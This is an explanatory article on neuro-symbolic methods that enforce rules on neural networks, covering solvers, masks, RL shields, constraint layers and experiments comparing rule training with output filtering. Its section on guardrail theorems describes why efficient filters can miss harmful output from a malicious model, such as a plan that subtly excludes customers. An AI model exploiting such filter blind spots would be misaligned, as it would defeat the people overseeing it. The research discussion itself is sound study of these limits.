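*CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to facts that a language model proposes after reading a document. A solver derives the answer from these facts. A gate restricts them to a fixed vocabulary that excludes the answer and every intermediate conclusion, so the model cannot supply a conclusion for the solver to repeat. The system also reads each document twice and withholds the answer if the two readings lead to different results.

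On 240 legal questions that required two to four steps of reasoning, the best method without a solver scored 87.9%. A solver without the extra checks scored 98.8%, and the version with the restricted vocabulary and two readings scored 97.1%, counting withheld answers as wrong. The gain in accuracy therefore came from the solver. The checks can still be useful to someone who would rather get no answer than a wrong one.

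The researchers measured that trade-off on a set of questions about contracts by adding another check, in which a language model compares the facts with the contract again. With the DeepSeek model, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had survived the two readings, along with 51 correct ones. With Seed, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones, so most of the answers it withheld were correct. Reading a document twice helps catch random slips, but it doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake both times.

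### Turning text and images into symbols

A solver operates on symbols, so another component must first convert an input, such as a contract or an image of a traffic light, into symbols. The solver's guarantee covers only the steps after this conversion. Like a mask, the filter accepts any misreading of the input that satisfies the constraints.

The solver's verdict also doesn't show whether the translation was right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) examines cases in which a faulty translation and a correct one get the same verdict. For instance, if a translator swapped red and green, the solver would return the same verdict. Detecting the swap requires comparing the symbols with the original sentence, which is a form of the concept test.

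Language models can make that comparison, but they make mistakes too. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey of translation methods, describes solver feedback as rigorous but partial, and language-model feedback as able to cover the full meaning but without guarantees. Agreement among several translators, as in ARc, reduces errors, but the translators can still all make the same mistake.

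Translating text into symbols is hardest when the symbols stand for judgments. *PL-Guard* (2026) turns a written safety policy into probabilistic rules about facts such as "the response is harmful" and "the model refused". The logic combines these facts reliably, but it does not determine whether a response is harmful, which is most of the difficulty.

An early experiment by Nye, Tessler and colleagues (2021), reported in *Improving Coherence and Consistency in Neural Sequence Models with Dual-System, Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, compared an explicit check with a neural one. A language model wrote stories about families one sentence at a time. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, translated each sentence into family relations, and a solver checked those relations against a small hand-built world model, which included rules such as "nobody's parent is also their uncle". If a sentence contradicted the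 story so far, the system rejected it and drew another, up to ten times. A second version replaced the translation and the solver with an off-the-shelf neural network that checked whether sentences contradicted each other.

People then read the start of a story and chose whether the rejected sentence or its replacement made more sense as a continuation. They preferred the replacement 84% of the time when the world model checked the sentences, and 51% when the neural network did, which is no better than chance. For stories whose opening the system had mostly written itself, the figures were 79% and 58%. Participants saw only cases where the filter had rejected a sentence, so these percentages measure the quality of its interventions rather than of whole stories.

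GPT-3 was also a neural network, and it translated well enough for the explicit check to work. It only had to fill in a few relations, while the other network had to recognise any contradiction. Nye and colleagues expected the method to suit tasks with a few critical rules that people can write down. Both networks are long out of date, so the 51% is weak evidence of how well a current model would do as a checker.

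The same researchers also tested simpler stories about people moving objects between rooms, where the filter rejected 53.1% of the sentences GPT-3 proposed. If the filter is accurate, its rejection rate gives a rough removal test, as do the probabilities that a mask removes.

### A guarantee for each output

The case for filters rests on a difference between an average and a single answer. A low average semantic loss means that violations are rare, but it does not identify which answers break the rule. A check on each output does. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that symbolic checks should take priority over pure learning when people can state the rule exactly, checking an answer is cheap compared with finding one, and violations are costly. They propose this design, where $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $g(x)$ is a symbolic solver's:

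$$\hat{y} = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } f(x) \text{ passes the check} \\ g(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Every output has either passed the check or come from a solver that cannot break the rule, so the guarantee holds however bad the network is. The check must be compulsory, because a language model with optional access to a solver may not call it, or may not use the result.

The main example is Sudoku. SATNet, a 2019 network with a trainable logical component, solved 98.3% of puzzles like those in its training data, which had 31 to 42 digits filled in, and 3.2% of harder puzzles with 17 to 34. A newer network, AKOrN, reached 89.5% on the harder puzzles with heavy computation. The proposed design would accept AKOrN's valid answers and use a solver for the other 10.5% of puzzles.

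Sudoku makes this argument look stronger than it is in two ways. First, a proper puzzle has only one solution, so an answer that obeys the rules and keeps the printed digits is also correct. The traffic-light rule, by contrast, permits three readings of every picture, at most one of which is right. Second, Kong and colleagues report that a conventional solver takes about 42 microseconds on the hardest puzzles, while a neural network takes about 10 milliseconds. If the puzzle is already in symbolic form, the solver could complete it without the network, more than 200 times faster. The design makes more sense where no fast solver exists, or where a network has to read the puzzle from a photograph first.

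One objection to checking outputs is that larger networks will eventually stop making mistakes. Kong and colleagues reply partly by citing the failures of existing networks, but that evidence will soon be out of date. They say they would abandon their position if a purely neural system kept violations below 1% on a benchmark of unfamiliar problems chosen in advance. Their argument that checking takes very little time will stay relevant for longer. Checking a Sudoku takes less than a microsecond, so even a network that is right 99.99% of the time would benefit from the check.

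Another objection is that real rules are rarely as complete as those of Sudoku. Kong and colleagues answer that a partial check is better than none. In drug discovery, for instance, software can enforce the known rules of chemical bonding while a network estimates toxicity. But the guarantee covers only the bonding, and people may care most about toxicity.

### Harm that an efficient filter cannot detect

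A perfect filter may be impossible to build even when a policy defines exactly which outputs are forbidden. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) considers language models that can produce text of any finite length. It proves that a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given output breaks the policy. If no such algorithm exists, a filter that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

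An algorithm may also exist but take far too long to run. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any language model, there could be a second model, about equally fast, whose outputs are harmful by some measure. No efficient filter can tell those outputs from the first model's harmless ones. A filter is efficient here if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, so it may use more computation than the model it checks. The corresponding theorem about filtering prompts covers only filters that use much less computation than the model, as lecture notes from MIT (2026) emphasise.

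The theorem depends on three assumptions:

- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are problems that someone can set quickly but that take a chosen, much longer time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security rests on unproved assumptions.
- Neither the model nor the filter can look up how harmful an output is. They may have seen examples, or an approximate description of harm, during training.
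- The second model is malicious. Ball and colleagues construct it for the proof, and the theorem does not say how likely ordinary training is to produce anything similar.

The theorem rules out a general guarantee that some efficient filter will work for every model and every definition of harm. It still leaves much filtering possible, and Ball and colleagues point out that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A program can directly check a traffic-light reading, a Sudoku or a formal proof. The theorem therefore does not conflict with the argument of Kong and colleagues, who limit their case to rules that people can state and that take little computation to check. It also gives no estimate of how much harm a practical filter would miss.

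Ball and colleagues conclude more broadly that an AI system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgment. They are discussing designs in which a powerful, untrusted model supplies the intelligence and external filters determine what is safe. A filter weaker than the model may miss harmful material. Builders would have to make an equally capable filter trustworthy too, and could then use it in place of the untrusted model. Ball and colleagues add that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is.

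The argument about an equally capable filter assumes that judging an output takes about as much ability as producing it. This is false for proofs and puzzles but more plausible for another of the paper's examples, a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of customers. A filter could check the plan's arithmetic and format without noticing the exclusion. Whether the model writes such a plan depends on its learned dispositions, and the theorem does not show how to train better ones.

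## Training with the constraint switched on

Engineers can also switch a filter on before training begins. The rule then holds throughout training, and the weights adapt to the filter. But a network learns from the consequences of its outputs, and blocked outputs have no consequences unless the training program penalizes them. Without that penalty, the network can learn its task but very little about the rule.

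Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that can be negative. Training adjusts the policy, the network that scores the actions, to increase the total reward.

### What a network learns from a blocked action

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has four actions with equal scores, so it picks each with probability 0.25. The agent picks the first action and gets a reward of 1. Ordinary training then raises the first action's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each, all multiplied by a step size. If the third action breaks a rule and software masks it, as it would mask a forbidden token, the other actions have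 probability 0.33 each. The same reward then raises the first score by 0.67 and lowers the second and fourth by 0.33 each, again multiplied by the step size, while the third score does not change.

With a step size of 1, the forbidden action has probability 0.23 once the mask is removed. That is slightly below the original 0.25, because the first action's score went up, but above the 0.16 of each permitted action the agent did not pick. Masked training makes forbidden actions less likely only indirectly, by making rewarded actions more likely.

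The outcome is different if the software uses the mask to choose the action but computes the update from the unmasked probabilities. The third score then falls by 0.25, although the agent never tried that action. (After a reward of −1, it would rise by 0.25.)

### Shields

A simple mask blocks actions that are forbidden now, while a shield can also block actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a shield from a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment. Their software treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. It finds all the states from which the agent can always avoid breaking the rule, and permits only actions that keep the agent within those states.

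One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, and each new valve setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could be full three seconds later. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two places for a shield. A pre-shield works like a mask, limiting the agent to a list of safe actions. A post-shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces an unsafe choice with a safe one. The post-shield works with any learning algorithm, but they warn that the replacements can bias what the agent learns.

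The bias depends on how the training program treats the action the agent chose. Suppose an agent chooses to drive through a red light and the shield brakes instead. If the program credits "drive" with the reward for stopping safely, the agent will learn to value driving at a red light as highly as braking. The program can instead penalize the choice, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that this doesn't guarantee that the final policy will avoid unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

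### Removing the shield in Snake

In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake. A snake wins by eating all the apples of its own colour before its opponent finishes, or by cutting the opponent off. At each crossing, the shield uses a model of the opponent to calculate each corridor's risk of a collision within the next 15 steps, and blocks any corridor whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold.

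The researchers trained four versions of an agent for 270,000 steps each. The rewards encouraged reckless play, with 100 points for a win, 10 for an apple, −50 for a tie and −100 for a loss. One version trained without a shield, and another with a strict shield that blocked any corridor with a risk above 1%. The other two trained with an "informed shield", which also gave the agent −100 for every blocked action. One of these shields was strict, and the other blocked only corridors with a risk above 50%. Each version then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

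| Training | Wins without shield | Wins with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.13 | 95.97 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 | 39.06 | 93.26 |
| Strict shield, blocked actions penalized | 776 | 919 | 60.28 | 97.50 |
| Permissive shield, blocked actions penalized | 741 | 925 | 45.05 | 96.89 |

With the shield on, the differences between the four agents over 1,000 games were small enough to be due to chance. Without it, the agent trained with no shield won 172 more games than the one trained behind the strict shield. Penalizing blocked actions closed less than half of that gap.

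The shield's rule concerns collisions, so wins measure rule-following only indirectly. Könighofer and colleagues also paused training every 10,000 steps, played 1,000 games without a shield and counted the losses caused by collisions. Agents trained with a shield had more of these losses than the agent trained without one, even when they received penalties. A more cautious agent, rewarded mainly for eating apples, showed the same pattern, although combining the strict shield with penalties reduced its collisions considerably. No agent lost through a collision while the strict shield was on.

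The researchers suggest that the penalties worked poorly because they may have made it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is. An unprotected agent gets its −100 right after the move that causes the crash, while an informed shield penalizes a move that might lead to a crash several steps later.

The unprotected agent learned this by crashing many times during training, and all the shielded agents earned more reward than it did in that period. Crashes do no harm in Snake, but a car or a factory robot could not learn this way.

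### Fading the shield out

Gradually removing the shield during training might prevent most crashes while still letting the agent learn from a few. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, tested this in six small grid worlds where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. They kept the shield on for the first 1,000 of 5,000 training episodes, then either switched it off at once or applied it with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table shows the average number of episodes with a violation across the six worlds.

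| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield faded out | 27 | 5 |

The agents that abruptly lost their shield ended up safer than those that never had one. Unlike the shielded Snake agents, they kept training after the shield was gone and could learn from their own mistakes, which may explain why the two results seem to contradict each other.

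The figure of 5 is the best result for any method that eventually removes the shield. The difficulty of the grid worlds may explain much of this result. In one, an agent acting at random reached the goal about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% with one. Shielded agents could therefore find a safe route early and keep to it after the shield was removed. Carr and colleagues tested the agents in the same worlds they had trained in, so the experiment does not show whether the agents would avoid danger elsewhere.

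*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) also proposes using a shield early in training and lifting it gradually. It warns that an agent that never experiences some situations may become too cautious.

### Removing action masks

Huang and Ontañón tested removing masks in a simple strategy game, where an agent had to select a unit on a map and order it to harvest resources. Most squares contain no unit the agent can use. On the largest map, a random choice would be valid about once in 300 tries. For comparison, they trained other agents without a mask and deducted 0.01 points for each invalid action. The results are averages over four training runs, and each game lasted at most 200 steps.

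| Map size | Score with mask | Score after removing mask | Invalid selections per game after removing mask | Score of penalized agent | Invalid selections per game by penalized agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 33.5 | 64 | 40 | 0.02 |
| 10 × 10 | 40 | 25.9 | 129 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 16 × 16 | 40 | 17.3 | 165 | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| 24 × 24 | 40 | 17.4 | 150 | 0.5 | 0 |

On the three larger maps, the penalized agents learned the rule almost perfectly but harvested almost nothing. The masked agents learned to harvest, but most of their selections were invalid after the mask was removed. They still learned something about validity, since about a quarter of their selections on the largest map were valid. This fits the example with four actions, where rewarding one action slightly reduces the probability of the forbidden one.

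Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion about removing masks. In *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, they report that when agents are trained with masks on Craftax and MiniHack, two games of exploration and survival, their performance collapses once the masks are removed. A masked network gets no signal for distinguishing states where an action is valid from states where it is not. The researchers measured a correlation of nearly 0.8 between its internal representations of the two kinds of state.

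They also explain why training without a mask can fail. Suppose an agent has to walk down a corridor to a staircase and then choose "descend", which is invalid everywhere else. Every failed attempt in the corridor lowers the score of "descend". Because the network uses the same weights for all states, the score at the staircase falls too, before the agent has ever been there. If the agent starts with $n$ equally likely actions, the probability of descending on arrival is at most

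$$\frac{e^{-K}}{n},$$

where $K$ is the total push against the action that has carried over from the corridor. When $K$ is 3, the agent is at most a twentieth as likely to descend as it was at the start. An agent that learns from its mistakes can thus learn too broad a rule, "never descend", which would also explain some of its obedience.

Zabounidis and colleagues address the problem by training with the true mask and also teaching the network to predict which actions are valid. After training, these predictions replace the true mask. The agent scored 43.2 with the predicted mask, compared with 43.9 with the true one. The weights now encode which actions are valid, but the system still needs a masking step to apply that knowledge, so this does not test the policy without a mask.

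### Filters that are meant to stay on

An agent may not need to learn the rule if a filter will always enforce it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent trained behind a filter can eventually perform as well as any safe agent, provided that the filter prevents every violation, restricts the agent as little as possible and stays on in use. The theorem applies to the agent and filter together, so it is compatible with the Snake agents' poor results without the filter.

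Some agents may nevertheless learn to rely less on the filter. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), on robot policies, calls it critical to use the same filter in training and deployment, because the policy learns from the effects of the filter's corrections to avoid unnecessary ones. This gives the agent an incentive to follow the rule when a correction would interfere with its task, but not when the corrected action works just as well.

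### Constraint layers

A constraint layer applies the same arrangement to networks that do not act in an environment, correcting their output during both training and use. In *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?*, Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2024) built one for networks that generate tables of artificial data, such as medical records in which a patient's maximum haemoglobin level cannot be below the minimum.

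The layer handles rules that compare weighted sums of numbers. Suppose the rules are $x_1 \ge x_2$ and $x_2 > 5$, which together imply $x_1 > 5$. The layer goes through the numbers in a fixed order and moves each one only as far as the rules require. If the network produces $x_1 = 7$ and $x_2 = 3$, the layer keeps the 7 and raises the 3 to just above 5.

But the corrected second number would be the same if the network had produced 2 or 4 instead of 3. The gradient for that number is therefore zero, so this example does not train the network to produce a permitted value itself.

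The researchers added the layer to five kinds of generator and tested each on six datasets. In 16 of the 30 combinations of generator and dataset, most of the rows generated without the layer broke a rule, while no rows generated with it did. The researchers also compared using the layer throughout training with adding it only after training. The table gives the F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, of other models trained on the generated data and tested on real data.

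| Generator | No layer | Layer added afterwards | Layer present in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| WGAN | 0.463 | 0.462 | 0.483 |
| TableGAN | 0.330 | 0.328 | 0.375 |
| CTGAN | 0.517 | 0.512 | 0.516 |
| TVAE | 0.497 | 0.495 | 0.507 |
| GOGGLE | 0.344 | 0.348 | 0.409 |

Generators trained with the layer did better in 29 of 30 comparisons and tied in the other, across all the measures of quality, including how easily a classifier could tell artificial rows from real ones. So the weights had adapted usefully to the layer. But the layer was on during testing in both cases, so the comparison doesn't show how the generators would perform without it. They may have learned the rules, or they may have learned to produce values that turn out well after the layer corrects them.

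### Semantic probabilistic layers

The traffic light example shows how much a network can come to depend on its layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues introduced the semantic probabilistic layer in 2022. It is an exact filter built into the network that deletes forbidden combinations of outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For larger rules, it uses circuits like those used for semantic loss. The network beneath it can also represent dependencies between outputs.

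Suppose a picture shows only the red lamp lit, and the network again gives red 0.8 and green 0.6. As with any exact filter, rescaling lowers the loss for the correct reading by an amount equal to the semantic loss. During training, this removes exactly the part of the loss that would push the network to obey the rule.

The effect on the green lamp is easy to calculate. Writing $r$ and $g$ for the two probabilities as before, the loss with the layer and its gradient are

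$$L = -\ln\frac{r(1-g)}{1-rg}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = \frac{1-r}{(1-g)(1-rg)}.$$

The gradient for green is 0.96 with the layer and 2.5 without it, and with the layer it shrinks to zero as red approaches 1. If training takes red to 1 and leaves green at 0.6, the layer always outputs the correct reading and the loss is zero. If the layer were then removed, the network would assign probability 0.6 to both lamps being lit, up from 0.48 before training.

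Training need not end there, because other pictures also change the weights. Marconato and colleagues report that training to the optimum with a probabilistic layer produces internal predictions that comply with the constraint. But the example shows that this cannot be true in general of layers that rescale. It can be true of a layer that deletes forbidden combinations without rescaling, because the loss then still includes the semantic loss.

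### A language model trained under a grammar

*GrammarRL* trains language models whose output must follow a grammar, using reinforcement learning that needs no correct answers. For each input, the model samples three texts under a token mask, and a search for more probable texts adds a fourth. A frozen copy of the original model scores each text on how probable it is given the input and how well the input can be reconstructed from it. Training then raises the probability of texts that score better than the others in their group and lowers it for those that score worse.

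One task was to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in a sign language. In one example, the original model gave "THE" a probability of 0.82 and started with it. The grammar then forced it to finish with THEREFORE-DESC, a gloss it had given a probability near zero. The model trained with the constraint avoided this mistake. For the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, this training raised the translation score from 0.342 to 0.570 on a scale from 0 to 1. Across three tasks and three model sizes, the average gain was 9.8 points out of 100.

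The model may also follow the grammar better without the mask. *GrammarRL* computes its scores and updates from unmasked probabilities, so making a valid text more likely takes probability away from other texts, including invalid ones. The first score also penalizes texts that the model would be unlikely to write without the mask. But a valid text that scores worse than its group loses probability, some of which may go to invalid texts.

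The published experiments do not settle the question, because the mask was on in both training and testing. The smallest trained model still produced THERE-DESC, another of these forced glosses, about 67 times in 2,000 test outputs, which suggests that it relied on the mask. Testing the original and trained models with the mask removed would take little extra work.

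## The same rule in training and at the output: direct comparisons

Other experiments do test the network with the rule machinery removed. In the four below, researchers trained one network with a rule, applied the same rule or a similar one to the outputs of another, and measured both networks.

### A network that imitates its own corrected answers

The part after "but" usually decides whether a review such as "the plot is thin, but the acting is superb" is favourable. In *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016) made this a rule for a network that classifies sentences as positive or negative: a sentence of the form "A but B" should get the same label as B alone. They tried to move the rule into the network's weights by rule distillation, in which a network learns to imitate a corrected version of its own answers.

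The correction is a soft projection. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for sentence $x$, the corrected probability is

$$q(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, \exp\{-C\lambda\,(1 - r(x, y))\}.$$

Here $r(x, y)$ is the rule's degree of truth if the sentence gets label $y$, $\lambda$ is the engineers' confidence in the rule, and $C$ sets the overall strength of the correction. The $\propto$ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1. With an infinite $\lambda$, the formula would delete every answer that does not fully satisfy the rule. Hu and colleagues used $\lambda = 1$ and $C = 6$ for the "but" rule, so a very confident network can outweigh the correction.

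Suppose the network gives a whole sentence a 0.4 probability of being positive, but gives the clause after "but" a probability of 0.9. By the paper's formula, the rule has truth 0.95 if the sentence is labelled positive and 0.55 if it is labelled negative. The exponential factors are 0.74 and 0.07, and the corrected probability of "positive" is about 0.88.

During training, the program recomputes these corrected answers for every batch. The loss is a weighted sum of two penalties, one for missing the true label and one for differing from the corrected answer. The weight on the second penalty grows during training. Afterwards, engineers can use the network alone, which amounts to testing it with the rule removed, or correct its answers once more with the same projection.

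On a standard set of 1,821 test sentences, Hu and colleagues reported that distillation raised the bare network's accuracy from 87.2% to 88.8%. Projecting an ordinary network's answers raised it only to 87.9%, so most of the benefit seemed to have entered the weights. A network they trained with the projection on throughout scored 88.3% with it but 85.1% without it, below the 87.2% of the network trained without the rule. This fits the results for shields and masks.

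These differences are small enough for chance to matter. In *Revisiting the Importance of Encoding Logic Rules in Sentiment Classification*, Krishna, Jyothi and Iyyer (2018) trained the ordinary network 100 times on whole sentences, changing only the random starting point. Its accuracy ranged from 83.47% to 87.20%. They then ran the published distillation code 100 times for each version and averaged the results.

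| Training | Projection at test time? | Accuracy in the 2016 paper | Average of 100 runs | Average on "but" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 87.2% | 87.66% | 80.25% |
| Distillation | No | 88.8% | 87.97% | 82.17% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 87.9% | 88.73% | 89.56% |
| Distillation | Yes | 89.3% | 88.77% | 89.13% |

On the roughly 210 test sentences that contain the pattern, distillation gained about two percentage points and projection more than nine. With projection on, distillation made no useful difference. Projection has an advantage here beyond blocking answers, because it runs the network a second time on the clause after "but". The distilled network has to find that clause and weight it correctly in a single pass.

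In a separate set of runs, Krishna and colleagues trained only on whole sentences, without labels for the phrases inside them. Accuracy on "but" sentences was 78.7% for the ordinary network, 79.0% with distillation and 83.4% with projection alone. A network that used word vectors from ELMo, a language model pretrained on millions of sentences, reached 86.5% with no rule.

On these sentences, projection changed the ordinary network's answers by an average KL divergence of 0.27, compared with 0.26 for the distilled network and 0.13 for the one with ELMo. Distillation therefore barely reduced the correction, while ELMo's pretraining on ordinary text cut it by about half. With ELMo, projection no longer produced a statistically significant improvement.

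The "but" rule is only a rule of thumb, which complicates the comparison. Nine people rated each sentence, and they often disagreed. Projection helped most on the ambiguous sentences and lowered average accuracy on those with the clearest ratings. A network that doesn't always follow the rule may therefore have correctly learned that the rule has exceptions in English.

The 2016 paper's other task had stricter rules. A network tagged the words of news text as parts of names, and a tag for the middle of an organisation's name could not follow a tag for the start of a person's name. The F1 score was 89.55 without rules, 89.80 for the distilled network alone and 91.11 with projection. Even in the original figures, most of the gain came from projection.

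### 243 rules for road scenes

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides 243 rules for labelling a collection of 22 driving videos. Boxes in the videos mark road users and traffic lights, and each box has labels from a set of 41, such as "bus", "turn left" or "red traffic light". Most of the rules forbid a pair of labels on the same box, such as red and green for a traffic light. Others require, for example, that anything crossing the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules permit about 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

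The researchers kept only rules that every label in the dataset obeyed. Six detectors trained on those labels still broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions at every cut-off tested, and most predictions broke about two. All six sometimes labelled a light as both red and green. A prediction with no labels also breaks exactly two rules, so some of the violations may come from boxes where the detector was not confident of any label.

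To put the rules into training, Giunchiglia and colleagues added a fuzzy penalty to the loss:

$$L_\Pi = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{243} \bigl(1 - t(r_i)\bigr)$$

Here $t(r_i)$ is the degree of truth of rule $i$, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The experiments tested weights of 1, 10 and 100 with each of the three common t-norms. They measured each detector's accuracy under a lenient and a strict standard for how well a predicted box must overlap the true one. The penalty improved accuracy in 22 of the 36 comparisons, but it never significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule.

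They also repaired finished predictions with a MaxSAT solver, which took about a millisecond at most. Changing as few labels as possible removed every violation but made all six detectors less accurate. Penalizing each label change according to the detector's usual reliability for that label and its confidence in that case never lowered accuracy. The table gives average precision under the lenient standard, averaged over the six detectors. Higher is better.

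| Method | Average precision | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 29.57 | More than 90% |
| Łukasiewicz penalty in training | 30.25 | No significant reduction |
| Repair with the fewest changes | 29.30 | None |
| Repair weighted by reliability | 29.64 | None |
| Penalty and weighted repair | 30.35 | None |

Combining the penalty and the repair gave the best result, or tied for it, in 11 of the 12 pairings of detector and standard. The penalty made the detectors somewhat better at recognising road scenes, and the repair made their outputs obey the rules. The researchers reported each method at its best setting, so the accuracy gains are probably slightly overstated, but this doesn't affect the finding about violations. By the removal test, the penalty changed the weights but didn't teach the detectors to follow the rules.

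### Consistent answers from language models

A language model may say that an albatross is a bird but deny that it is an animal. ConCoRD, a system from 2022, corrects such contradictions after the model has answered, using a MaxSAT solver to flip some of its answers to related questions until they are consistent. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, instead fine-tuned models with semantic loss and called the results LoCo-LMs. They took the probability of the answer "yes" as the probability that the model accepts a statement. If this probability is 0.9 for "an albatross is a bird" and 0.6 for "an albatross is an animal", the rule "if it is a bird, it is an animal" holds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.64.

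Both methods started from Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters. The training facts covered seven things, including an albatross, a daffodil and a computer. The test had 12,636 facts about 85 other animals and plants. LoCo-LM training used the rules but not the facts that appear only as their conclusions. Implication consistency is how often the model accepts a rule's conclusion when it accepts the premise.

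| Method | Implication consistency | F1 on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Macaw-Large, unchanged | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| ConCoRD | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the same facts | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| LoCo-LM | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The LoCo-LM scored well without a solver, so it passed the removal test. It also took about a third less time to run than ConCoRD. Ordinary fine-tuning failed because about 90% of the facts were false, so the model learned to reject almost everything.

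The difference between 0.99 and 0.91 is weaker evidence for training over filtering than it looks, because ConCoRD relied on another network to predict which statements imply or contradict each other, while the LoCo-LM learned from the dataset's own rules. A solver that applied those rules to all the answers at once would score 1.00. The rules also made less difference when training included more labelled facts. With 5% of all the facts, ordinary fine-tuning reached a consistency of 0.82 and semantic loss reached 0.92. With 75%, both reached 0.98.

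Calanzone and colleagues then varied the rules, using Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model. They trained one version only on implications, another only on the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, and a third on both. The table shows how often each version's answers to the test facts were consistent with one another, averaged over four ways of wording the question. "Reversed implication" refers to rules such as "if it is not an animal, it is not a bird".

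| Training | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation | Reversed implication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Implications only | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.52 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.68 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

With a negation score of 0.01, the version trained on implications gave a statement and its negation the same answer about 99% of the time. Since it was right about nearly all the plain statements, it must have been wrong about nearly all the negated ones. It also did little better than the untrained model on reversed implications ("not B" implies "not A"), although these are logically equivalent to the originals. A language model gives "an albatross is not an animal" its own probability, separate from that of the plain statement, and training on implications never used such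 negated sentences.

The version trained on negation succeeded just as narrowly. It scored 0.92 when the permitted answers were "true" and "false" and 1.00 with "yes" and "no", but 0.01 with "correct" and "incorrect" and 0.00 with "right" and "wrong". Training had alternated between two sets of answer words, presumably the first two, so the model's ability to follow the rule seems to have depended on those words.

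Joint training largely fixed both problems. Negation consistency was between 0.76 and 0.91 for all four sets of words. But compared with training on implications alone, accuracy on facts fell from 0.98 to 0.75 and implication consistency from 0.99 to 0.76. Joint training of a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave similar scores.

The researchers tested transfer on two other datasets. For ConceptNet, a collection of everyday knowledge, they trained Llama-2-7B on six general categories, such as dogs and boats, and tested it on 432 more specific ones. F1 on facts rose from 0.21 to 0.72, implication consistency from 0.63 to 0.80, and negation consistency from 0.26 to 0.42. But consistency on reversed implications fell from 0.84 to 0.59, so the benefits transferred only partly.

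The other dataset, EntailmentBank, contains chains of scientific reasoning, such as an argument that melting ice keeps its mass. The researchers tested the models from the earlier experiment on it without further training. The version trained on implications scored 0.98 for chains of every length, while the untrained model's score fell from 0.87 to 0.63 as the chains grew longer. The high score may not show transfer, because every statement in the test is true and a model that always answered yes would score 1.00. The version trained on implications answered "yes" to 97% of the statements under one wording and "true" to 93% under another. Even the version trained only on negation scored 0.99 with yes-or-no answers, because it also answered yes to almost everything. A test that included false statements would be much more informative.

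### A loss and a layer on 18 tasks

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* compares a rule in the loss with a rule built into the output on a much wider range of tasks. The researchers trained networks for 18 tasks in three ways: without a rule, with semantic loss, or with a semantic probabilistic layer, which deletes forbidden combinations and rescales the rest. The layer stayed on at test time, but nothing enforced the rule on the networks trained with semantic loss. The table shows six tasks where the networks trained without a rule often broke it. Each result is an average over five runs. Rule-following is the share of test predictions that satisfy the rule, and it is always 1.00 with the layer.

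| Task | Rule-following, no rule | Rule-following, semantic loss | F1, no rule | F1, semantic loss | F1, layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi rankings | 0.06 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
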